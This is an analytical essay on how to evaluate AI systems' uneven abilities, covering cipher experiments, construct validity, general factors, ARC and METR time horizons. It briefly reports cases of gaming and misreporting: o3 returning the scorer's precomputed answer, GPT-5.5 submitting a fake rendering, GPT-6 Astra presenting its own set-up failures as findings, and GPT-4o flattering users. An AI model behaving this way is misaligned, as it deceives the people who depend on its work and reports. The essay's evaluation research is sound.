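*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for predicting where an AI system is likely to struggle. The first step is to describe the problem the system developed to solve, in terms of its training task, training examples and machinery. The second is to work out where a good solution to that problem would cause trouble in other tasks. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial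 memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Human backs ache partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs.

Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better at tasks that are common online than at equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They also expected likely inputs to help, but less. A person following a mechanical procedure with one right answer might not expect any of this to matter.

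How common an answer is matters because a model reads questions imperfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer). Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the letters it sees are 10 times as likely if the correct sentence was sent as if a wrong one was. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in English, it is still 10 times as probable overall. A model that read the letters perfectly would assign the wrong sentence zero probability, however common it was.

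The main experiment used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular on forums for hiding spoilers and is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. Most people would find a shift of 2 easier, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better with rot-13. McCoy and colleagues also varied how likely the sentences were. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unexpected ones of the same length, and shuffled the result to make very unlikely sentences.

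| Task | Favourable condition | Unfavourable condition | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | likely answer | unlikely answer | 51% and 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | likely answer | unlikely answer | 97% and 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common variant | rare variant | 42% and 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | likely input | unlikely input | 21% and 11% |

Some of the wrong answers were fluent English. GPT-4 decoded one message as a warning that "we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was that something was not exactly planned from the beginning. Poor spelling can't explain such errors, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

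These results date from 2023 and used the simplest possible prompts. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. People are somewhat prone to the same effect, as when proofreaders miss misprints because they see the word they expect. But a person who can decode one shift cipher can decode them all, whereas GPT-4 evidently had not learned the general procedure.

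In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason in steps. It did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. A 2025 experiment by An Vo and colleagues found the same weakness in models that interpret images. The models could count the legs of an ordinary dog or the stripes on a famous logo almost perfectly. When the researchers added an extra leg or stripe, average accuracy fell to about 17%, because the models mostly gave the usual number.

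The cipher problem has little practical importance now, since an agent that can run code can decode any shift with a few lines of it. The method is still useful, but McCoy and colleagues left later training out of their analysis because pretraining made up much more of the process. Reinforcement learning is now a major stage, so anyone using the method also has to ask what kinds of behaviour a checker rewards.

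### Ghosts, and what people can verify

In an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because training imitates what people have put on the internet. A zebra can run soon after birth because natural selection has already prepared its brain for it. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model enough ability to start learning from rewards. He thinks developers could and should make these systems more like animals over time. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

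In November 2025, Karpathy made a more specific claim about where the two kinds of mind differ. He wrote that ordinary software automates what people can specify, and AI automates what they can verify. A task suits reinforcement learning if the model can start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score for each. Progress should be fast on such tasks and slower on others, which would give AI systems a jagged profile of abilities.

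The timing of recent progress fits this account. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so it's hard to tell which change was responsible. Another index, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

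Verifiability also can't explain differences between tasks that are equally easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields. The two companies may have trained their models on different mixtures of problems.

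A model can also pass a check without doing the task. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster program, and o3 wrote code to find and return the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, just as natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants.

Developers can extend training to less clear-cut tasks by having another model judge the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that such a judge has the same limitations as the systems it grades. GPT-5.5 once submitted a fake three-dimensional rendering, and a judge could have caught it only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with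 each other. Because that gap is fairly small, AI judges may already be good enough to train models on much office work, though not on skills the judges lack.

### What models take from people

Since models learn from human writing, they may share human habits of thought. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and language models on logic problems, including Wason's card puzzle. In one type, participants judge whether a conclusion follows, regardless of whether it is true. If all flowers need water, and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. Many people accept such arguments because they already believe the conclusion.

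Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer matched the facts. They also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. But on the card puzzle, the larger models did much better than the people and made different mistakes.

These effects may not all come from copying human writing. Using what one already knows to judge an argument usually works, so any mind that learns from experience might pick up the habit. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a capable model trained on something other than human writing, and nobody has one.

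Later training can strengthen human biases or add new ones. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and several models. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues traced both effects to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

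Training on human ratings introduces further weaknesses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The model's behaviour changed soon after the objective did, which is unusually direct evidence that training shapes character. The flaw was also inherited from people, who like to hear that they are right.

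The AI systems that Karpathy calls ghosts are therefore less alien than the word suggests. Their bodies, memories and origins are unlike ours, but they learned from our writing and our approval. An evaluator can expect them to make some mistakes that people make and some that no person would, but can't assume that a familiar mistake has the same cause as it does in people.

### Unevenness in research and office work

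In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks to find out how far they could do its own staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

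The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. But when they asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, even though they had supplied many examples.

November's new models changed the scores, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated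 their own output above better human work.

Karpathy's claim predicts the gap between defined and open-ended tasks, since a program can test whether code runs but not whether a chart communicates well. The models' failure to follow Epoch's style is more puzzling, because pretraining teaches them to continue patterns, which should make them good at learning from examples. Perhaps they pick up patterns more easily in text than in visual design.

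In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Training that rewards finished answers may give a model little practice at checking its own set-up for flaws. This explanation is only a guess, because inexperienced human researchers make the same mistake.

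McCoy's method leads to a better-supported explanation of why models overrate their own work. A model writes text to which it assigns a high probability, so if it favours such text when judging, it will tend to favour its own. In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks than people did to text the models found more predictable, whether or not they had written it.

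The 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra needs another explanation. Both companies pretrain on text and then use reinforcement learning, so the cause must lie in details they don't publish, such as the choice of tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

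This gap doesn't fit the claim about verification. Serving code should be fairly easy to check, because a program can test whether its output is correct and measure how fast it runs. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems to need more judgement.

Other features of training may explain the gap. Few organisations serve models to hundreds of millions of users, and they keep most of the code for doing so private, so models have probably seen few examples. This would fit McCoy's finding that models do worse on rare tasks. Testing such code can also require many expensive chips, which would not meet Karpathy's condition that attempts be cheap.

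Fixing a fault may simply be harder than finding it. In November, OpenAI described how it uses agents to keep ChatGPT fast. The agents find the cause of a slowdown, but fixing it "is the hard part". Whoever repairs a fault must keep everything else working, as well as identify what went wrong. An agent that monitors training runs also has an easier standard to meet. If nine out of ten runs are healthy, it will be right 90% of the time by always reporting that all is well.

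Task length probably isn't the main reason agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of serving tasks. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%, well below the actual 35%. Even at that constant failure rate, serving tasks would have to be about six times as long as monitoring tasks to explain the gap. However, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may pick long ones more carefully. Their choices may also have changed since March, so better delegation could account for some of the improvement.

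Research judgement is a clearer case of a task hard to verify. A company may need months and a very expensive training run to learn whether an idea was good, so a model can't practise on thousands of examples. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

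But the same researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They said people had supplied the ideas they discussed from the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. If the researchers are right about Codex, agents have begun to contribute ideas in a field where ideas can't be checked quickly, perhaps because skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems.

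## What tests built for people measure in a machine

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, which Americans normally have to pass to practise law. Two years later, a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI had made up. People who pass the bar exam very rarely invent precedents, so the exam doesn't test for it.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is still useful for assessing people because the skills it covers tend to go with many that it leaves out. Someone who can apply contract law to an unfamiliar dispute has usually also learned to read carefully, and can remember what a client said last week. Examiners have no reason to test skills that nearly every candidate has, since doing so wouldn't separate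 strong candidates from weak ones. A machine may pass the exam without having these untested skills. Using its score to predict its legal work therefore requires new evidence, such as whether models with higher exam scores also do better work for clients.

When a person succeeds at one sophisticated task, that is evidence of wider ability. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, doubts that the same is true of a machine.

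Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who cite the Wyoming case, conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. A psychological test, they argue, is more than a set of questions. It includes a statistical model that its makers fitted to the answers of a particular population. In a simple version, a person's score X on one question is

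X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α reflects how easy the question is, and ε covers everything else. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a language model saw a question and its answer during training. It will do better on that question than a person of equal ability, so invariance fails. Researchers can look for such failures by estimating α and λ separately for people and for models.

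Without this check, a meaningless result can look human. In personality questionnaires, people rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring is reversed for some statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. If half the statements are reversed, a program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, average human scores on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would seem to have an ordinary personality.

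Intelligence tests have a further weakness when developers know the type of puzzle in advance. Chollet points out that developers can then work out the solution themselves and write it into the program, so the program's score reflects their intelligence. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program for solving geometric analogies.

### The general factor in people and in models

Exams predict untested skills in people largely because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. The average correlation between scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. One way to find it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If every pair among k tests has the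 same correlation r, this sum captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. That is 55% for ten tests with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 10% for ten unrelated tests. In people the share is usually 40% to 60%.

Language models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models and 5 benchmarks.

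Some of the difference from people comes from the tests. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Longer tests give more reliable scores, which correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, so they were also more alike than the tests in a full human battery. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the choice of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

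The models also differed from one another much more than people in an ordinary sample do. If a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, arithmetic and long jump, all three scores would rise with age and correlate strongly, though reading has little to do with jumping. Similarly, newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights. Sühr and colleagues suggest that such factors may partly measure how much computation went into pretraining.

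Krakauer also asked whether the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. He divided the models by period and analysed four benchmarks: one on general knowledge, two on mathematics and one on programming.

| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
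| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason in steps. But the 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. Four models with random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component of around 60% on average. His comparison of the two middle periods, which uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period, is better evidence. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them, and release date had little influence because each period was short. Seven is still a small number, and he describes his results as preliminary.

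He also concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the evidence doesn't support this. After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, he found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. But when all five benchmarks have about the same weight in the general factor, subtracting it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. Their average correlation then has to be about −1/4, whether or not any trade-off exists.

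A strong general factor in models means that a model that beats others on one benchmark will probably beat them on the next. It doesn't mean that the model is about equally good at both by human standards, or that human tests are valid for models. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 10, 8 and 6 on visual puzzles. The correlation is perfect, yet all three have extremely jagged profiles. Benchmark scores also don't necessarily predict performance on other work. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on a benchmark index but differed by 17 points on realistic tasks.

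The factors below the general one also seem to differ from the human ones. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll classification: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Their four-part model didn't fit the data. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. The tests may have been too similar to separate the four abilities, but the result is some reason to doubt that a classification based on correlations between people's test scores also fits machines.

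### Two frameworks built on the human template

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of AGI on that classification. The table breaks down their totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 by ability.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
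| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a fixed list partly because people keep changing the criteria for AGI as machines meet them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise counts it as a strength that developers can't narrow the list after seeing what their system does well. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to expose missing abilities, because they compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. Ordinary benchmarks can hide a missing ability when a system uses a strength to make up for it, a workaround they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of past events. They object that this takes a lot of computation and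 fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated information.

Their objection to rereading is a claim about results, so evaluators could test it by giving systems work that lasts for weeks. If a system does the work well, it matters little whether it remembers like a person or consults its notes. If it fails, the cause is the missing ability on the human list. The list is therefore a useful guide to what might be missing, but a low score on one ability doesn't prove that a system can't do the tasks people use that ability for.

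The total is harder to defend. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, or 90%, but only 21 of the other 60, or 35%. Giving those four abilities more weight would put GPT-5 much closer to AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging the scores because exceptional strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

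They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition excludes independent action but doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that answers every question but never finishes a project by itself might therefore count as AGI.

Google DeepMind's framework avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The tasks would be private, and the comparison group would be adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each of the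 ten faculties, a system would be scored by the percentage of those adults it outperformed, and there would be no overall score.

Burnell and colleagues chose human faculties because decades of experiments support them, and because they expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers don't yet know which weaknesses cause which failures. They call the list a starting point and think some parts of human cognition may well be irrelevant to machines. They also mention abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly or perceiving distance with lasers.

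Some of these choices show that the human pattern fits machines poorly. People can only take in text by seeing, hearing or touching it, but language models receive it directly. The framework therefore includes "text perception", which has no human equivalent, with the proposed standard that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Percentages also have a ceiling, like the ten-point maximum for each ability in the AGI score, so a system that beats everyone in the sample gets the same result however far ahead it is.

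### A test chosen to be easy for people

The ARC tests rely on people in a different way. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their designers intend every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, introduced the first version in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

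The first version of ARC-AGI stayed hard for AI for about five years. A 2020 competition drew 913 teams, and the winner solved only about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Models that reason in steps raised scores sharply from late 2024. The second version, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score that May was 3%, by OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

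The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. People can solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

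Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Astra was the first model to reach 100% on any set-up. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard set-up, at 79%.

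The low score in March was good evidence that AI systems were bad at learning unfamiliar games in few moves. It was weaker evidence about their intelligence as a whole, because the designers had looked for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. Someone could equally build a test from 20-digit multiplications, allowing one second for each, and every person would score zero. The human figure of 100% also needs care. For the second version, the designers tested more than 400 people and kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two of them had solved it, which is a much lower standard than requiring that the average person could solve it.

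The designers say that they are measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and that they will need new tests as it closes. Such a test is good at finding weaknesses, but a rise in score from 1% to 100% doesn't mean that a system has gone from almost no intelligence to the human level.

Training can also raise scores without improving the ability the designers meant to measure. Programs can generate and check millions of similar puzzles, and a model that trains on them has less to work out during the test. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt didn't explain the code or mention ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data.

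The difference of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, often called a harness, which controls what the model sees, what it can store and which tools it can use. If the adapted harness only let the model keep notes or use its normal way of managing a long task, the standard score understated what the model could do, much as a mental arithmetic test understates what someone can do with pen and paper. If the harness included advice about how to approach grid games, some of the credit belongs to the engineers who wrote it. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to run other companies' models on an equally well-adapted harness, and to try OpenAI's on unrelated tasks.

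Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and users never use the model alone. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tools also invalidate a test. If a system looks up historical events online, the test no longer measures how much history it remembers. They suggest that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

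### Mistaking a failure for a missing ability

The difference between the two ARC scores is an example of a general problem that psychologists have met before. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), distinguishes what a mind does (*performance*) from what it knows or could do in principle (*competence*). In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. This suggests that they know unsupported things fall, and that they drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

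Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, so its silence doesn't prove that it can't learn a language. In the 1970s researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone recommends similarly fair comparisons between people and machines, in which researchers give machines human limitations, give people the limitations of machines, or adapt the task to each. Image-recognition programs, for example, often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and a person given the same list might also have to give some odd answers.

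In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this distinction to language models and name two errors. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure. For instance, researchers led by Yair Lakretz found that people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

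A dispute about analogies is harder to resolve. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. On this view, the models could find the analogy but miscounted.

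Such a reply is convincing only if there is independent evidence for it. Otherwise anyone could excuse any failure by blaming some other difficulty, and no test could show that a model lacked an ability. Evaluators can get this evidence by removing the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer. If a model solves the scrambled puzzles when it has a tool for counting, counting was the problem. If it still fails, the case for a missing ability is stronger, as it was with Nim. Evaluators can also vary how long a model reasons before answering, since a model that fails a problem when it has to answer at once may solve it after a longer chain of steps.

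The second error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to assume that a model which succeeds at a problem by a different method from people doesn't really have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf argue that we should judge the method by whether it works generally. A program that has memorised a list of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't on the list, but a program with a general method for addition can, even if no person would do it that way.

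They expect the objection that human thinking is the right yardstick because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities but say that it shouldn't end there. Researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for, and may then revise the list of abilities based on what they find. This is a reasonable answer, but whether a model uses a human-like method still matters. If a model adds the way people do, evaluators can use what they know about people to guess where it will go wrong. If its method is unfamiliar, they have to find its weak points by testing.

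### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For the leading models of early 2025 this was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is often much less.

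The curve that METR fits gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 12 minutes. It should then succeed at 20% of five-hour tasks and about 6% of 25-hour tasks. A horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work.

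The time people take to complete a task has an advantage over most test scores, because it has a natural unit and no upper limit in principle. It also makes results from easy and hard tasks comparable. The method requires human difficulty to predict machine difficulty, contrary to the difficulty claim. Human difficulty was a good predictor within METR's tasks, where models succeeded less often as the human time increased. The difficulty claim is therefore too strong for this kind of work, even if it holds for a comparison between, say, chess and walking.

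The relationship probably doesn't hold for every kind of task. Copying out 10,000 numbers takes a person many hours and a computer almost no time, while a person can recognise a friend's mood in a second. Even within OpenAI's research, task length doesn't seem to explain why its agents succeeded so much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. A time horizon summarises performance on a particular mixture of tasks, so a different mixture could give a very different figure.

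Human times also depend on who does the work. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times might have a horizon of only a few minutes based on the maintainers' times. Most of the tasks had automatic scoring and clear instructions, unlike much office work. Long tasks are expensive to time, and if some people give up, averaging only the times of those who finish makes the task look quicker than it is. Problems that nobody has solved have no human completion time.

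### When human tests are the right ones

Sühr and colleagues are right that a human test doesn't automatically measure the same trait in a machine, but a test can be useful without measuring a hidden trait. In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished tests that serve as signs of a trait, such as a vocabulary test used to predict success as a manager, from tests that are samples of the behaviour itself, such as a typing test for a typist. Signs depend on correlations that may not hold in machines, but a sample works for any candidate, provided that it includes the important parts of the job.

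Human tests are therefore most useful for finding out whether a machine can replace people at particular work. A translation agency that already tests applicants by having them translate three contracts can give the same contracts to a model. It should also add checks for errors that a human translator would hardly ever make, such as inserting a clause that isn't in the original. The bar exam is also partly a sample of the work, because some of its questions ask candidates to draft a document from a file of materials, as lawyers do, but it gives poor evidence about the rest of a lawyer's job.

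Human tests also come with norms, which are records of how large groups of people scored. A score of 74% on a new benchmark means little until readers know, for example, that 98% of adults scored lower. But norms help only if the comparison group is appropriate. OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam result in about the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez argued in 2024 that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had failed the exam before. He estimated that GPT-4 had done better than at most 69% of July candidates, and about 48% of those who passed.

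The third advantage is that researchers can use the same questions to compare machines with people, and newer machines with older ones, because psychologists have used some tests for decades. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues recreated two well-known image-recognition tests in 2019, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a comparison between a model and a group of people on one test may not hold on another.

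Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of benchmarks designed for people among five human-centred assumptions that may be holding research back, though they acknowledge that such assumptions are often useful. Evaluators must also test people if they want to compare a machine with them. But to predict what the machine will do in a new situation, they need evidence from machines, because a human score supports that prediction only through links between abilities that researchers have established in people.

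## Measuring machine ability without the human pattern as template

Evaluators who stop assuming that machines share the human pattern of abilities still have to choose tasks and interpret the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer some principles for doing so. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what a mind does or in how it does it. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but it still has to find food and a mate. AI systems have neither need, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider them the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

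### Why there is no neutral total

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any neutral weighting can turn many abilities into one number. Suppose, for example, that system A scores 95 on one task and 40 on another, while system B scores 65 and 70.

| Weight on the first task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 73 | 67 |

The two systems tie when the tasks count equally, and a small change in the weights can put either one ahead. The choice of formula can also break the tie. An evaluator who thinks a serious weakness should count heavily might use the geometric mean, which gives A about 62 and B about 67 even with equal weights.

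The weights are arbitrary only if the evaluator wants to measure intelligence itself. A company that needs the first task four times as often as the second has a good reason to use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which give A a score of 84 and B a score of 66.

### What an odd error proves

Slight changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition network mislabel it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the networks never learned what the objects were. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, that the networks were responding to real patterns that people don't notice. They altered pictures slightly so that a network mislabelled them, taking a dog for a cat, for example, and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network learned to recognise ordinary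 pictures fairly well. The changes that made the first network take a dog for a cat must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

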